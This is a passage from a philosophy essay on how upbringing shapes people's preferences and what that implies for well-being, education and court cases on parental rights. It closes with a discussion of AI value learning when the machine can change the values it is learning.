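But some desires persist however often a person reviews the facts. Brandt accepted that these desires count as rational, since facts and logic have influenced them as much as they can. A family that wants its teaching to pass his test therefore has a reason to start early and be thorough. If Ruth's aunts had mocked her until no amount of information could change her contempt for bookkeeping, that contempt would count as rational.

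The therapy can also remove desires that had nothing wrong with them. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who vividly pictured digestion might lose the wish to eat with others. It would be strange to conclude that dinner with friends had never been good for him.

### An adviser with full information

In Peter Railton's version, published in 1986, what is good for a person is what an ideal adviser would want her to want if the adviser were about to take her place. The adviser is the same person with full and vivid information about herself and her situation, and without any errors of reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and longs for a glass of milk. He does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to want clear liquids.

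Asking what a fully informed adviser would want for a person is better than asking what she would want for herself if she knew everything. If she knew everything, she would have no use for a map or a piano teacher, but either may be good for her as she is.

Lonnie is an easy case because his upbringing hardly matters. He wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how. The pianist is a harder case. Railton constructs an adviser by adding information to the person as she actually is, so the adviser starts with that person's desires and temperament. The adult pianist's adviser will probably be glad she had lessons, while the adviser of the footballer she might have become may be equally glad she had none. Both advisers know all the facts, but they disagree because they started with different values.

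Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single person could hold all the relevant experience of different lives at once. If Rosati is right, we can't make the comparison fairer by starting with the seven-year-old, before the two lives diverge, and letting her know both from the inside. What a life is like depends on the traits and concerns of whoever lives it. To know how a life of quiet devotion feels, the adviser would have to love stillness, and someone who loves stillness may be unable to appreciate a life of gambling as a gambler does. If the information did change the girl that much, she could ask why the opinions of the stranger she would become should determine what is good for her.

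The adviser may also be unkind. An informed Ruth who had come to love books might feel contempt for the actual Ruth. Railton could require the adviser to care about the person she advises, but then he would have to explain what she is supposed to care about. He can't answer "her good" without circularity, because that is what he set out to define.

### Asking which desires to form

Richard Arneson once equated a person's good with the satisfaction of the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, with full information and in a calm mood. By the time he wrote an essay for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2006 volume *Preferences and Well-Being*, he believed that some things are good for people whatever they want. The essay is about which desires people have reason to form, and it opens with Heathcliff and Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for each other ruins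 several lives, including their own. A pure desire theory gives poor guidance here, since it implies that someone who can control her desires should choose whichever ones she can most fully satisfy.

On Arneson's view, a desire is worth forming if it helps a person get things that are good whether or not she desires them. He grants that strong desires are useful when they are well aimed, but he thinks having more desire overall is neither better nor worse in itself. How a desire forms therefore matters mainly because of its results. The pianist's parents did well if the lessons led her to beauty, achievement and friends, and they would have done badly if she had learned to love something trivial by a gentler method.

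Rosati, in an essay in the same volume, gives the process more importance. People have more desires than they have time or money to satisfy, so they must choose and order their aims. Rosati describes this as a practical task for beings who can govern themselves. Good parents influence what a child wants in a way that equips her for this task and treats her as someone worth caring about. Parents could give a child excellent aims and still fail her if they left her unable to revise them.

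Arneson and Rosati would differ over a girl whose parents gave her a love of music by hypnosis while she slept. If the results were as good as those of lessons, Arneson's only objection would seem to be the risk. Rosati could say that the parents bypassed the abilities a person uses to make a good her own. Rosati's view fits the unease about Ruth better, because Ruth's aims are mostly decent but she lacked practice in questioning them. But Rosati has not removed the influence of upbringing from the standard. She distinguishes between kinds of influence by relying on the value of self-government, whether or not the child's family taught her to care about it.

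### Goods that nobody has to want

Objective list theorists give desires the least authority. Their lists typically include health, friendship, knowledge, achievement, pleasure and the appreciation of beauty. Upbringing affects how much of these goods a person gets, but not which goods belong on the list.

A desire theorist can reply that somebody's upbringing produced the list too. Philosophers spent their youth in libraries, and nearly every list they write includes knowledge, but they rarely include skill in running a kitchen. This is a good reason to check a list against the opinions of people who have lived differently. But the list's origin does not refute it, for the same reason that Ruth's childhood did not by itself discredit her wants. A desire theorist who thinks that such origins do discredit beliefs about value will have trouble explaining why they do not also discredit desires.

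Another reply is stronger. Suppose the pianist has a tone-deaf brother whose parents took him to a concert every week for ten years. He can now identify any Beethoven sonata but has never enjoyed any of them. If musical knowledge is good for people whatever they want, the concerts improved his life, but it seems more natural to say that they wasted his time.

The *capability approach* of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum partly avoids this, because it asks what a person is really able to do and to be. The brother needs the opportunity to hear music, but the approach doesn't imply that he is worse off for staying at home. Ruth may choose housework as long as she could have chosen something else. The approach was partly a response to people's contentment in bad conditions, which counts as success in surveys of satisfaction. Upbringing still matters, however, because it can affect what Ruth is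 able to do. A bookkeeping course is open to her and her sister will pay for it, but if nobody ever let her take the idea seriously, it is debatable whether she has a real opportunity.

Other philosophers combine the two kinds of theory. Parfit suggested that a person's good may consist in doing worthwhile activities and wanting to be doing them, with neither being enough alone. In a rough model of this view, each activity has a worth between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by how much the person cares about it, from 0 to 10. If piano playing has a worth of 0.8 and the pianist's caring is 9, it contributes 7.2 to her life. It contributes nothing to her brother's life, because he doesn't care about it at all. In an example from John Rawls, a man devotes himself to counting blades of grass. His caring is 10 but the activity's worth is 0, so it contributes nothing to his life either.

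On a hybrid theory, upbringing can change only one of the two numbers. The council with a pitch and no piano may still encourage the girl to love football, since football is also worth loving, but it could not make her life good by teaching her to love an empty field. This seems about right, and it explains why Zinke's parents did nothing sinister when they tried to interest their daughter in painting.

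Oddly, though, the hybrid theory implies that as long as Ruth doesn't care about reading, learning to read would benefit her only through its practical uses. A hybrid theorist can add that her life would go better if she learned to read *and* came to care about it. That gives her sister a reason to interest her in books before paying for lessons. A desire theory gives her sister no comparable reason, unless caring about books would leave Ruth with more satisfied wants.

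### A child with few settled wants

A two-year-old does not want an injection. If her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants now, a parent who has her vaccinated against measles makes it worse. Desire theorists therefore include the wants she will have later. This works for vaccination because nearly all the adults she might become will be glad not to have had measles. It does not help a parent choose between music and football for her, because the choice affects which wants she will have.

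Idealising a two-year-old's desires doesn't help much. If she understood vaccines, careers and death, her mind would no longer be a two-year-old's, and she has hardly any lasting values from which to build an ideal adviser. Brandt's therapy requires someone who can understand the facts. Mill relies on judges who have experienced both of the pleasures being compared. Every adult has experienced the pleasures of childhood and adulthood, but most can no longer enjoy a puddle for an hour, and by Mill's standard people who have lost the capacity for a pleasure are poor judges of it.

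Objective theories handle young children better. Health, affection and play are good for a small child even though she could not name them, and a neglected baby is badly off even if she has stopped crying for attention. Their lists of goods still need changes to fit children, since a toddler has few achievements and little autonomy. Nussbaum holds that an adult may turn down an opportunity to be educated but a child should actually get the education, because a six-year-old's refusal is weak evidence of what she would choose once she could judge.

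A hybrid theory that requires endorsement would imply that nothing is good for a baby, who cannot endorse anything. Anthony Skelton has proposed a version for young children that replaces endorsement with happiness. On this view, they do well when they are happy about things worth being happy about, such as play, loving relationships and intellectual activity. This adjustment seems sensible, but it means that what is good for a person changes in kind as she grows up, and someone has to specify when that change happens.

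### A person made to love laundry

Upbringing usually shapes a person's preferences only in part. Petersen explores the case of complete control by imagining a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order, either from metal and plastic or from flesh. One button produces an ordinary baby. Others produce someone who can't be tempted by tobacco, someone with an unusual love of mathematics, and someone who likes nothing better than making others happy. The most controversial button produces a person who enjoys clean, folded laundry the way humans enjoy a fine meal. Petersen argues that it is surprisingly hard to find a principle that permits the early buttons and forbids the last.

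Making the launderer is unlike brainwashing because she did not lose any earlier desires. Like everyone else, she did not choose her first desires. Humans evolved a taste for food, and breeders gave Labradors their love of fetching, but a Labrador still really wants to fetch and is better off for doing it.

None of the corrected-desire theories implies that anything is wrong with her life. She gets what she wants. Vivid facts about washing would not change a desire that is part of her design, and her fully informed adviser would share it. An objective list theorist could object that she has little knowledge or art. Petersen answers that she might turn to Shakespeare or Mahler after a long day of laundry, as humans do after dinner. A hybrid theorist has to decide how much clean sheets are worth, and they are presumably worth something, since people pay for them.

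Petersen asks who is worse off because someone pressed the button, even if the launderer's life is a poor one. If the maker had ordered a sculptor instead, a different person would have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Petersen allows that making the sculptor may be better if only one of them can be made, but if both can, making the launderer just adds another worthwhile life. He admits the idea still feels "fishy" to him, though he doubts the feeling deserves much weight.

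In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) tries to justify the feeling that something is wrong with willing servitude. He makes the case as favourable to the makers as he can, imagining servants who are as intelligent as humans, happy, free to leave and never asked to do wrong, and who have wanted to serve from their first moment. But they want nothing else. Such a servant vacuums, for example, because a human wants a clean room. Bales argues that all its desires derive from someone else's, and that a being which treats its own agency as a mere extension of another's will lacks self-respect. He adds that the makers disrespect it by creating it that way. For both reasons, he thinks the servant's autonomy is impaired, and he regards autonomy as a central good in any life.

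Bales does not object to the servant's desires having an outside cause, since everyone's do. He considers Alfred Mele's view that an influence is illegitimate if it compels a person, for instance by implanting at creation a desire she cannot shed. Humans may never shed the desire for food, but they have many other desires they can revise, while a servant with only one concern has no others. Bales concludes that the servant's makers could avoid this kind of wrong by giving it a wider range of desires.

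Petersen and Bales are partly describing different beings. Petersen's launderer loves laundry for itself, much as the pianist loves the piano, and would keep washing clothes even if nobody needed them. Her desire does not derive from anyone else's, so Bales's argument about derived desires doesn't apply to her, as he more or less acknowledges. Petersen also supposes that she could reason herself out of her love of laundry, even if this is as unlikely as a human reasoning himself out of eating, and he says it would be wrong to make her continue if she did. Bales's case against creating her has to rest on why she was created and how hard it would be for her to change.

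Bales replies to the non-identity problem that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier wrongs her even if the meal does her no harm. In an example from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than never have lived. However, Kavka's case is convincing partly because we assume that the child will hate being a slave, whereas Bales's servants don't want any other life.

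Several writers blame the makers. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that creating obedient servants with human intelligence is unethical. Pruss (2026) goes further and holds that making an artificial person for any purpose treats that person as a mere means, even if the purpose is for it to live its own free life. This objection would also apply to parents who have a child in the hope that she will live freely, unless making a person differs in some relevant way from having a child. Petersen answers Kantian objections by arguing that people may use one another as means while respecting each other's ends, and that the launderer is pursuing her own ends.

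Creating a being can be wrong even if its life is good for it. Only Bales's claims about self-respect and autonomy suggest that the servant itself is missing something, and accepting them requires believing that autonomy is good for a being that has never wanted it. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, relies on a similar idea of self-respect when he argues that people should not, in general, be designed so that their goals always match those of others. A desire theorist will not accept that the servant is missing something, since it has no unsatisfied desire to govern itself. Bales himself worries that he may be projecting human needs onto it. The corresponding claim about Ruth is easier to believe, because she grew up with the ordinary human capacity to want other things and her village left much of it unused.

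Petersen also thinks that if people stopped wearing clothes and there was no more washing to do, we would have a duty to dirty some clothes for the launderer. He does not suggest altering her to love gardening instead, although that might satisfy her just as well. He seems to give her actual desires the priority that Zinke could not derive from the value of satisfaction, even though he knows who gave her those desires.

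## Which preferences educators may instil

Whoever presses a button on Petersen's Person-o-Matic decides what someone will want before she exists. Parents have far less control over their children, but they cannot avoid having some. If the pianist's parents had let her skip her lessons, she would have spent those hours with the children on her street and learned to want some of what they wanted. So nobody can fault an upbringing just for shaping a child's wants. A critic has to explain what was wrong with how it shaped them, and parents and teachers need to be able to defend what they did.

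Educators may owe a defence of the preferences they instil to the child who has to sit through the lessons, to the adult she becomes, who has to live with the results, and to the other citizens who will share a country with her. A defence that satisfies one of these people may not satisfy the others.

### When the grown child approves

The pianist's parents could point out that she thanks them now. This would be an appeal to *retrospective endorsement*, a person's later approval of the upbringing that formed her. Parents often appeal to it because they have to act before the child can give meaningful consent. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient similarly assumes that she will be glad when she wakes up.

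A patient's approval of her operation counts because she judges it by standards she already had. A pianist who came to love music through her lessons judges them by that love. We might say her approval justifies the lessons because she understands what is good about music, but any such understanding also came from the lessons. Before her approval could support them, we would need to know that they taught her to hear something worth hearing and did not merely make her enthusiastic.

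Different upbringings can also each produce adults who approve of them. The pianist is glad she had lessons, but if she had become a footballer instead, she could be just as glad to have had none. Both upbringings pass the test, so it cannot help her parents choose. This does little harm when both options are good, but Ruth also approves of how her village raised her, and JoJo approves of how his father taught him to be cruel. The test even gives parents a reason to mould a child more thoroughly, because a child who never learns to doubt them is less likely to object later.

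In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), the British political philosopher Matthew Clayton argues that a child's later approval cannot make her upbringing legitimate if the upbringing can itself produce that approval. Clayton compares parents to a state, since both have power over people who did not choose to be under it. Many liberals think that a state should justify its power by principles that any free and equal citizen could accept, whatever her religion, and Clayton holds parents to the same standard. He thinks they may teach a child to be fair, but should not enrol her in a religion, or in any other disputed view of what makes life worthwhile, unless they can justify doing so by such principles.

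By this standard, most religious parents act wrongly when they bring up a child in their faith, even if she is later grateful. Many would reply that a family has to share what it cares about most, and that a child who lives with them will pick up their convictions whether or not they enrol her in anything. Clayton can allow that parents will influence her by example. But it is hard to draw a line between letting a four-year-old see her parents pray and letting her join in.

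Retrospective endorsement can be used more modestly, as evidence that an upbringing was good, while the justification for the upbringing comes from something else. As with Ruth's approval of her family's way of life, this evidence is stronger if the parents welcomed awkward questions than if they punished their children for asking them. Suppose that, among children of open-minded parents, 90 per cent of those raised well later approve of their upbringing, and so do 40 per cent of those raised badly. One child's approval then multiplies the odds that her upbringing was good by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. Among children whose parents punish doubt, the figures might be 95 and 93 per cent, and approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.02.

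This version also requires parents to consider that their child may not approve of the preferences they instil. A girl who gives up the piano at eighteen has lost the time she spent practising, but one who leaves a strict sect may lose her family and her home, and have no qualifications. Parents cannot know whether their daughter will come to share their enthusiasm, so they should be more cautious about what they teach if she would lose a lot by rejecting it.

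### Keeping the future open

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a standard that seems not to depend on what the child will later think. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he describes rights that others hold in trust for a child until she is old enough to exercise them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so as an adult. Similarly, parents can violate a child's right to choose her own life long before she can choose. Feinberg wanted education to send young people into adulthood with as many open opportunities as possible.

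He saw that upbringing also helps determine what kind of person will choose among those opportunities. He answered that a child has her own temperament and leanings from early on, and plays a growing part in forming herself. Parents who notice that their daughter sings all day are partly following her lead when they find her a teacher.

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future?" (2003), Claudia Mills replies to Feinberg that parents cannot keep every future open and should not try. A girl with ten free hours a week can spend one hour on each of ten activities or all ten on the piano. The first plan introduces her to many ways of life but probably rules out a career as a concert pianist. The second rules out most careers in sport. Sampling everything is also a particular kind of childhood. It may teach a child to treat her pursuits as things to try out, which is poor preparation for a life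 that depends on devotion to one of them.

Mills's reply defeats the demand that parents give a child as many options as possible, but not the weaker demand that they make sure she learns to read and count, could support herself, and knows that people live in other ways. The pianist's parents did all of this while closing off a career in football. Ruth's village failed to do most of it. Someone still has to decide which options a child must have, and that decision depends on a view about what adults need, not only on how many options remain open.

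### Autonomy as the aim

Other philosophers want schools to develop a child's ability to choose well among the options she has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse, Helen Ladd, Susanna Loeb and Adam Swift define autonomy as an ability to make and act on well-informed, carefully considered judgements about how to live. This definition describes a skill that teachers can try to pass on, whereas tests of whether a want is someone's own apply to wants she already has.

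Brighouse argues that teaching children how to examine a way of life serves their own interests. Some people cannot live well in the way their parents do. A gay boy whose family's religion condemns homosexuality, for example, may need to work out whether his parents are right, and how else he could live. Nobody can tell which five-year-olds will need this ability, so there is a case for teaching it to all children. Brighouse asks only that schools *facilitate* autonomy, by teaching pupils how to examine a way of life without pressing them to examine their own.

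In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Eamonn Callan argues that parents must avoid *ethical servility*, a condition in which a child grows up unable to take seriously the possibility that her parents' ideals are mistaken, partly because they have taught her an ignorant contempt for the alternatives. He doesn't object to parents passing on their own ideals. Ruth's grandmother could teach her to love cooking without making her servile, but her aunts came close to making her so when they taught her to laugh at a cousin who wanted to repair tractors.

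According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls objected to states requiring schools to teach autonomy because he thought this failed to respect members of religious sects who consider autonomy alien to their way of life. Rob Reich responds by requiring only a minimal form of autonomy. Gina Schouten defends a more robust form, arguing that citizens need it to get fair value from the opportunities a just society gives them.

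Rawls's worry has some force because teaching autonomy, unlike teaching typing, favours some ways of life over others. A girl who has practised asking for reasons may find it harder to be the kind of nun who obeys without asking. She will also probably approve of having learned to ask, so liberal parents who appeal to her later approval are arguing in a circle too. Their one advantage is that they have given her the means to criticise them. If she decides at thirty that questioning has made her restless and lonely, she can say why and join a convent. A woman who was raised to be servile has no comparable way to reach the opposite conclusion.

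### Teaching what is worth loving

Perfectionists hold that some ways of living are better than others and that educators may promote them. R. S. Peters's view of education as initiation into worthwhile activities is an example. On a perfectionist view, the pianist's parents do not need her later approval, because music is worth loving and they helped her to love it.

This view is attractive partly because it takes childhood seriously as a part of life, while the other standards mostly protect the adult a child will become. *Autonomy and Children's Well-Being* (Paul Bou-Habib and Serena Olsaretti, 2015) discusses how autonomy bears on a child's own well-being. A seven-year-old's well-being depends on more than her prospects. If her parents kept their enthusiasms to themselves until she could choose freely, her childhood would be duller, and she would know less about what she might love when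 the time came to choose.

Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raise a dilemma for anyone who makes flourishing the aim of education. People can flourish in very many ways. If educators accept them all, the aim gives teachers little guidance, and if they pick a few, they impose their own idea of a good life. A perfectionist can answer the first problem by accepting many kinds of good life but ruling out some lives, such as one spent despising one's neighbours.

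The second half is harder to answer, because the elders in Ruth's village were perfectionists too. They thought that keeping house was the best life for a woman, and they raised girls to think so. A perfectionist will rightly say that they were wrong, but a rule that allows people to teach what is truly worthwhile is only as safe as the teachers' judgement. This is a reason to allow parents more freedom than governments. A father with foolish ideals misleads two or three children, who will meet other adults, while a ministry that sets every school's timetable can mislead a whole generation.

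### Teaching and indoctrination

Even people who would let educators promote particular pursuits usually forbid indoctrination. Philosophers have tried to distinguish it from teaching in four ways. They mostly discuss beliefs, so each proposal needs adjusting to apply to preferences.

One proposal defines indoctrination by its *content*, so that a teacher indoctrinates when she passes on doctrines that nobody has shown to be true, such as a political creed. But a teacher can discuss a creed openly without indoctrinating anyone, and she can indoctrinate pupils with a true account of a battle if she drills it so harshly that they would never dare to question it. Applied to wants, the content test condemns teaching children to love worthless things, which is the same standard the perfectionist uses.

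A second proposal defines indoctrination by its method, as teaching that bypasses the pupil's reason, for example through ridicule or endless repetition. But nobody can reason a two-year-old out of biting her brother. If all non-rational methods were indoctrination, it would be indoctrination to teach a child any good habit before she can follow an argument, including the habits that later help her to follow one.

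John White, a British philosopher of education, proposed in the 1960s that indoctrination differs from other teaching in the teacher's aim. An indoctrinator wants the pupil to hold a belief unshakably. This explains why training a toddler can be innocent, since her parents may hope that she will eventually understand their reasons and even improve on them. But Ruth's aunts had no plan to influence her. They laughed because they found the idea of a woman mending tractors funny, and the effect on Ruth may have been the same as if they had planned it.

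That suggests judging teaching by its outcome, namely whether the pupil can still take contrary reasons seriously. On its own, this test would make a patient teacher responsible for a pupil's stubbornness. It works better as a test of how a way of teaching tends to affect pupils, provided that the teacher could have known of the effect. When applied to wants, it also has to allow for loyalty. If a doctor told the pianist that playing was ruining her wrists, she might go on for months before she cut down. She would pass the test if she could take the warning seriously, even if no single good argument could end her love of the piano.

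### Amish farms and the high school

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with three Amish fathers who had been convicted of keeping their children out of high school. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy belonged to communities that live by farming and keep apart from the modern world for religious reasons. Their children, aged 14 and 15, had finished eighth grade, but Wisconsin required school until 16, and a county court fined each father $5. The Court based its decision on the First Amendment, which protects the free exercise of religion.

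In his majority opinion, Chief Justice Warren Burger treated Amish children's preferences as learned rather than given. He wrote that Amish adolescents "must learn to enjoy physical labor", and that they learn such attitudes best by example and by doing the work. High school, he reasoned, would teach them to value competition and worldly success at the age when they should be growing into the life of the farm. He accepted that the farm and the school would produce different preferences, and ruled on who was entitled to decide between them.

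Wisconsin made a similar argument eight years before Feinberg, warning that Amish parents might deprive children of the chance to choose intelligently between Amish life and the outside world. Burger answered that one could say the same of any church school. He added that by requiring two more years of school, the state would "in large measure influence, if not determine, the religious future of the child".

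The first answer is weak, because a church school can teach religion and still prepare pupils for university. The second is stronger, since the state could not claim to be leaving the children alone. But a girl who attends school until 16 can still go back to the farm, though she may want to less, whereas a girl who leaves at 14 will find it harder to become a nurse. Mills would point out that learning to farm may also take those years. John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy their community, in which case nobody could choose to live in it.

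Much therefore depends on how badly the missing years would handicap someone who left. Burger called the state's worry about this "highly speculative", because the state had no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, noted evidence that many young people did leave. It mattered to him that the children had already completed eight grades, and he wrote that the case would be very different if the parents had refused all schooling. On the weaker version of the open future, White's approach is better, because he considered what a child can still do with the education she has.

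The decision protects only religious parents. Burger said that a family who rejected modern values for philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no such claim. This follows from the wording of the First Amendment, but a child's need for an education is the same whether her parents' reasons are religious or philosophical.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part. In his opinion, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, he objected that the majority weighed only the interests of the parents and the state. He argued that if a child is mature enough to disagree with her parents, a court should find out what she thinks before it exempts them, because "it is the student's judgment, not his parents', that is essential". Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said her religion was her only reason for leaving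 school. Douglas accepted the ruling in her case and dissented about the other two, according to the educational site Oyez Oyez Oh Yay.

Frieda's testimony raises the same problem as retrospective endorsement, since her parents had taught her the religion she appealed to. But Douglas's proposal to ask the children is useful even if her answer was not independent of her upbringing. If Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy had wanted to stay at school, a judge would have found out by asking them. The majority replied that the state had prosecuted the parents without relying on any conflict with their children, and left open what a court should do in such a conflict.

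The Amish themselves give some importance to choice, baptising people in late adolescence, when each young person voluntarily accepts the rules of the church. Someone with doubts can refuse at that point, an opportunity Ruth never had. By then, however, the young person would have spent several years away from any other way of life, so accepting is weaker evidence than it would be if they had seen more of what they were giving up.

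### Five storybooks in Maryland

The parents in *Yoder* wanted to remove their children from school altogether, but those in a more recent case wanted to remove them only from particular lessons. In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its English lessons, five of them for children between about 5 and 11. Schools at first excused children whose parents objected, but the board ended this the next year, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud et al. v. Taylor et al* (2025), six of the nine justices ordered the board, while the case continued, to warn these parents before using the books and to let their children leave the room.

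Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called the books "unmistakably normative". In one, a prince marries a knight and the whole kingdom celebrates. He thought a high school student could see that a popular practice is not necessarily right, but that a very young child would take everyone's joy as a sign that the marriage was good. The board had also suggested replies for teachers. If a child said that someone born a girl cannot be a boy, the teacher might answer that the comment was hurtful.

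Alito took his test from *Yoder*, under which teaching burdens parents' religious freedom if it poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they wish to pass on. He said courts should consider the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures pupils to conform. A school cannot avoid the test by calling its lessons mere exposure to ideas.

Alito's account of how stories influence small children is plausible, but he had no measurements of these books' effects. A lower court had called the evidence "threadbare" because it did not show how teachers were using the books. Alito replied that parents need not wait for the harm before they sue. That may be sound law, but it leaves the size of the threat unknown. In the German trial, even months of meetings with a mentor changed children's prosociality only modestly. A few stories, on their own, would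 probably do little to change a faith that a family practises every day.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Constitution forbids schools to compel children to act against their religion but does not protect them from exposure to other views. She relied on a 1943 case in which the Court ruled that schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, but could teach them what the salute meant. She also read the board's guidance differently. It told staff that no pupil had to change how they felt, and suggested that a teacher tell a religious child, "I understand that is what you believe, but not everyone believes that." She noted that, in the exchange Alito quoted, the child's remark begins with "That's weird", and the teacher asks pupils not to use negative words about people's identities.

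Her main objection was that Alito's test has no clear limit. A picture book about women scientists that says "Girls can do it all!" contradicts what some parents teach, and lessons on evolution may too. In earlier cases, parents had objected to stories about wizards and to mixed gym classes. Alito acknowledged that many books for young children are normative. If so, a court cannot distinguish the storybooks from the rest of the curriculum on that basis, and has to rely on the other factors he listed, such as age and pressure.

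Sotomayor's line would be too permissive as a general rule for educators, even if it fits the Constitution. She accepted that ridicule can amount to coercion, which would cover some of what Ruth's aunts did. But a school can narrow a child's sympathies without forcing or mocking anyone, by never giving her a reason to take another view seriously. This would fail Callan's test, which applies to parents as much as to schools.

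Clayton's standard also restricts both sides, since parents should not enrol a child in their religious view of marriage and the school should not promote a rival view that only some citizens could accept. Teaching children to treat gay classmates with respect is easier to defend to citizens of every faith, and the parents in the case said they taught their own children to respect everyone. They and the board still disagreed about whether a story can teach that respect by showing a happy wedding. A perfectionist who thinks such weddings are worth celebrating would not need to separate teaching respect from promoting a view of marriage, but would have to explain why parents who disagree with that view should send their children to be taught it.

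Brighouse's argument draws attention to a pupil who will turn out to be gay and who might never appear in court. The right to leave the room belongs to the parents, and using it may harm this child most, because the story could have been the first sign that gay people can be happy. This is a good reason to have such books at school, but a weaker reason to read them to five-year-olds in a way that merely replaces their parents' authority with the teacher's. An eleven-year-old can discuss why people disagree about marriage, and so gets more practice in judging for herself. Sotomayor pointed out that the Court's order treats both ages alike, although Alito had said that age matters.

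Children's own views play a small part in the case. At a public meeting in 2023, a pupil asked the board to let students like her opt out of books that went against her religious beliefs. According to a news report that Alito cites, a board member felt "kind of sorry" for her and wondered how far she was "parroting dogma" learned from her parents. Sotomayor warned against attributing one member's remarks to the whole board. The remark implies that a belief counts for less if a child's parents taught it to her. By that reasoning, a classmate who had learned from a storybook that two men can marry would be parroting the teacher. To find out whether either child had thought about what she believed, an adult would have to ask for her reasons and see how she answered an objection.

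## Machines that learn values from people whose values change

*Value learning* means having a machine infer what people want or value from their behaviour, judgements or words, and act on it. Engineers have mostly relied on evidence such as which option someone picked or which of two answers she rated higher. This reveals less than an adult can learn by asking a child the reasons for her beliefs. Like welfare economics, value learning takes people's wants as its standard, and that standard can change. But an economist can usually study people without changing them, whereas an assistant that talks to someone every day may alter the wants it is supposed to learn.

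### From choices to a reward function

Many AI systems learn by trying things and repeating whatever scores well, a method called *reinforcement learning*. The scores come from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system might do. For chess, a programmer can write the rule in one line, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for looking after a child, so researchers have tried to make machines infer it from people.

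In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes a person's actions and searches for a reward function that would make sense of them. People make mistakes, so most versions assume that a person usually, but not always, picks what she values most. The standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to

exp(β × value of the option),

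where β measures how reliably she follows her own values. Suppose a girl values an afternoon of games at 5 and an afternoon of piano at 2, and β is 1. She then chooses games about 95 per cent of the time. The machine works backwards. From 95 afternoons of games out of 100, it infers that games are worth 3 points more to her than the piano.

That inference depends on the assumed β. Values of 10 and 4 with a β of ½ predict the same choices, so her behaviour cannot show whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weaker preferences and chooses carefully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more extreme result, in which even a machine that favours simple explanations cannot rule out that a person systematically chooses what she wants least.

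Companies that make chatbots often train them using people's ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers and say which is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts, and engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the raters usually answer a narrow question, such as which response follows the instructions better. Their verdicts are evidence of a standard for good answers, but provide little evidence of what any particular user wants from life.

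Both methods normally assume that the reward function stays the same, so an afternoon of piano gets the same number however much the girl has changed. A machine that learned her values when she was seven would keep acting on those values as she grew up. If it learned from her choices at seven and at seventeen together, it would treat the difference between them as noise.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such assumptions are in 94 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values. It found that 82 per cent of the papers used preferences to stand in for values, and 53 per cent treated values as static. The second figure is unreliable because each paper's two annotators agreed on this question only 51 per cent of the time. The sample also probably overstates how much the field as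 a whole relies on preferences, because it consists of papers that cite four well-known ones, mostly about training on human ratings.

### When the machine can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of fixed values. The usual model for planning, a Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the states the person can be in:

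⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of actions the machine can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, and each state of mind θ has its own reward function, R_θ. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the current ones and the machine's action. The model represents influence through T, since an action can now change the person as well as her surroundings.

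In this model, a child can give a year of piano lessons one score before taking them and a different score afterward. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single plan is best according to every reward function the person might come to have.

They define a state of mind broadly, to include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because present methods cannot reliably separate the three. The model therefore does not distinguish between discovering a want and acquiring one, a distinction that parents also find hard to make. A girl who learns that the piano is less dull than she expected looks the same in the model as a girl who comes to like dull things.

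A programmer could try to avoid the ambiguity by treating the girl's state of mind as another fact about the world and using a single reward function that depends on it. This works once somebody has decided whose values to use in scoring each event. A small example shows that this decision cannot be derived from the mathematics.

### Two years of piano or two years of games

A child values a year of piano at 2 and a year of games at 5. A year of piano would change these values to 10 and 3, and a year of games would change them to 1 and 6. A second year of the same activity would not change them further. A machine must choose between two years of piano and two years of games for her, and it can score each plan by her values at the start, as each year begins, or at the end.

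| Values used | Two years of piano | Two years of games |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Current | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Final | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

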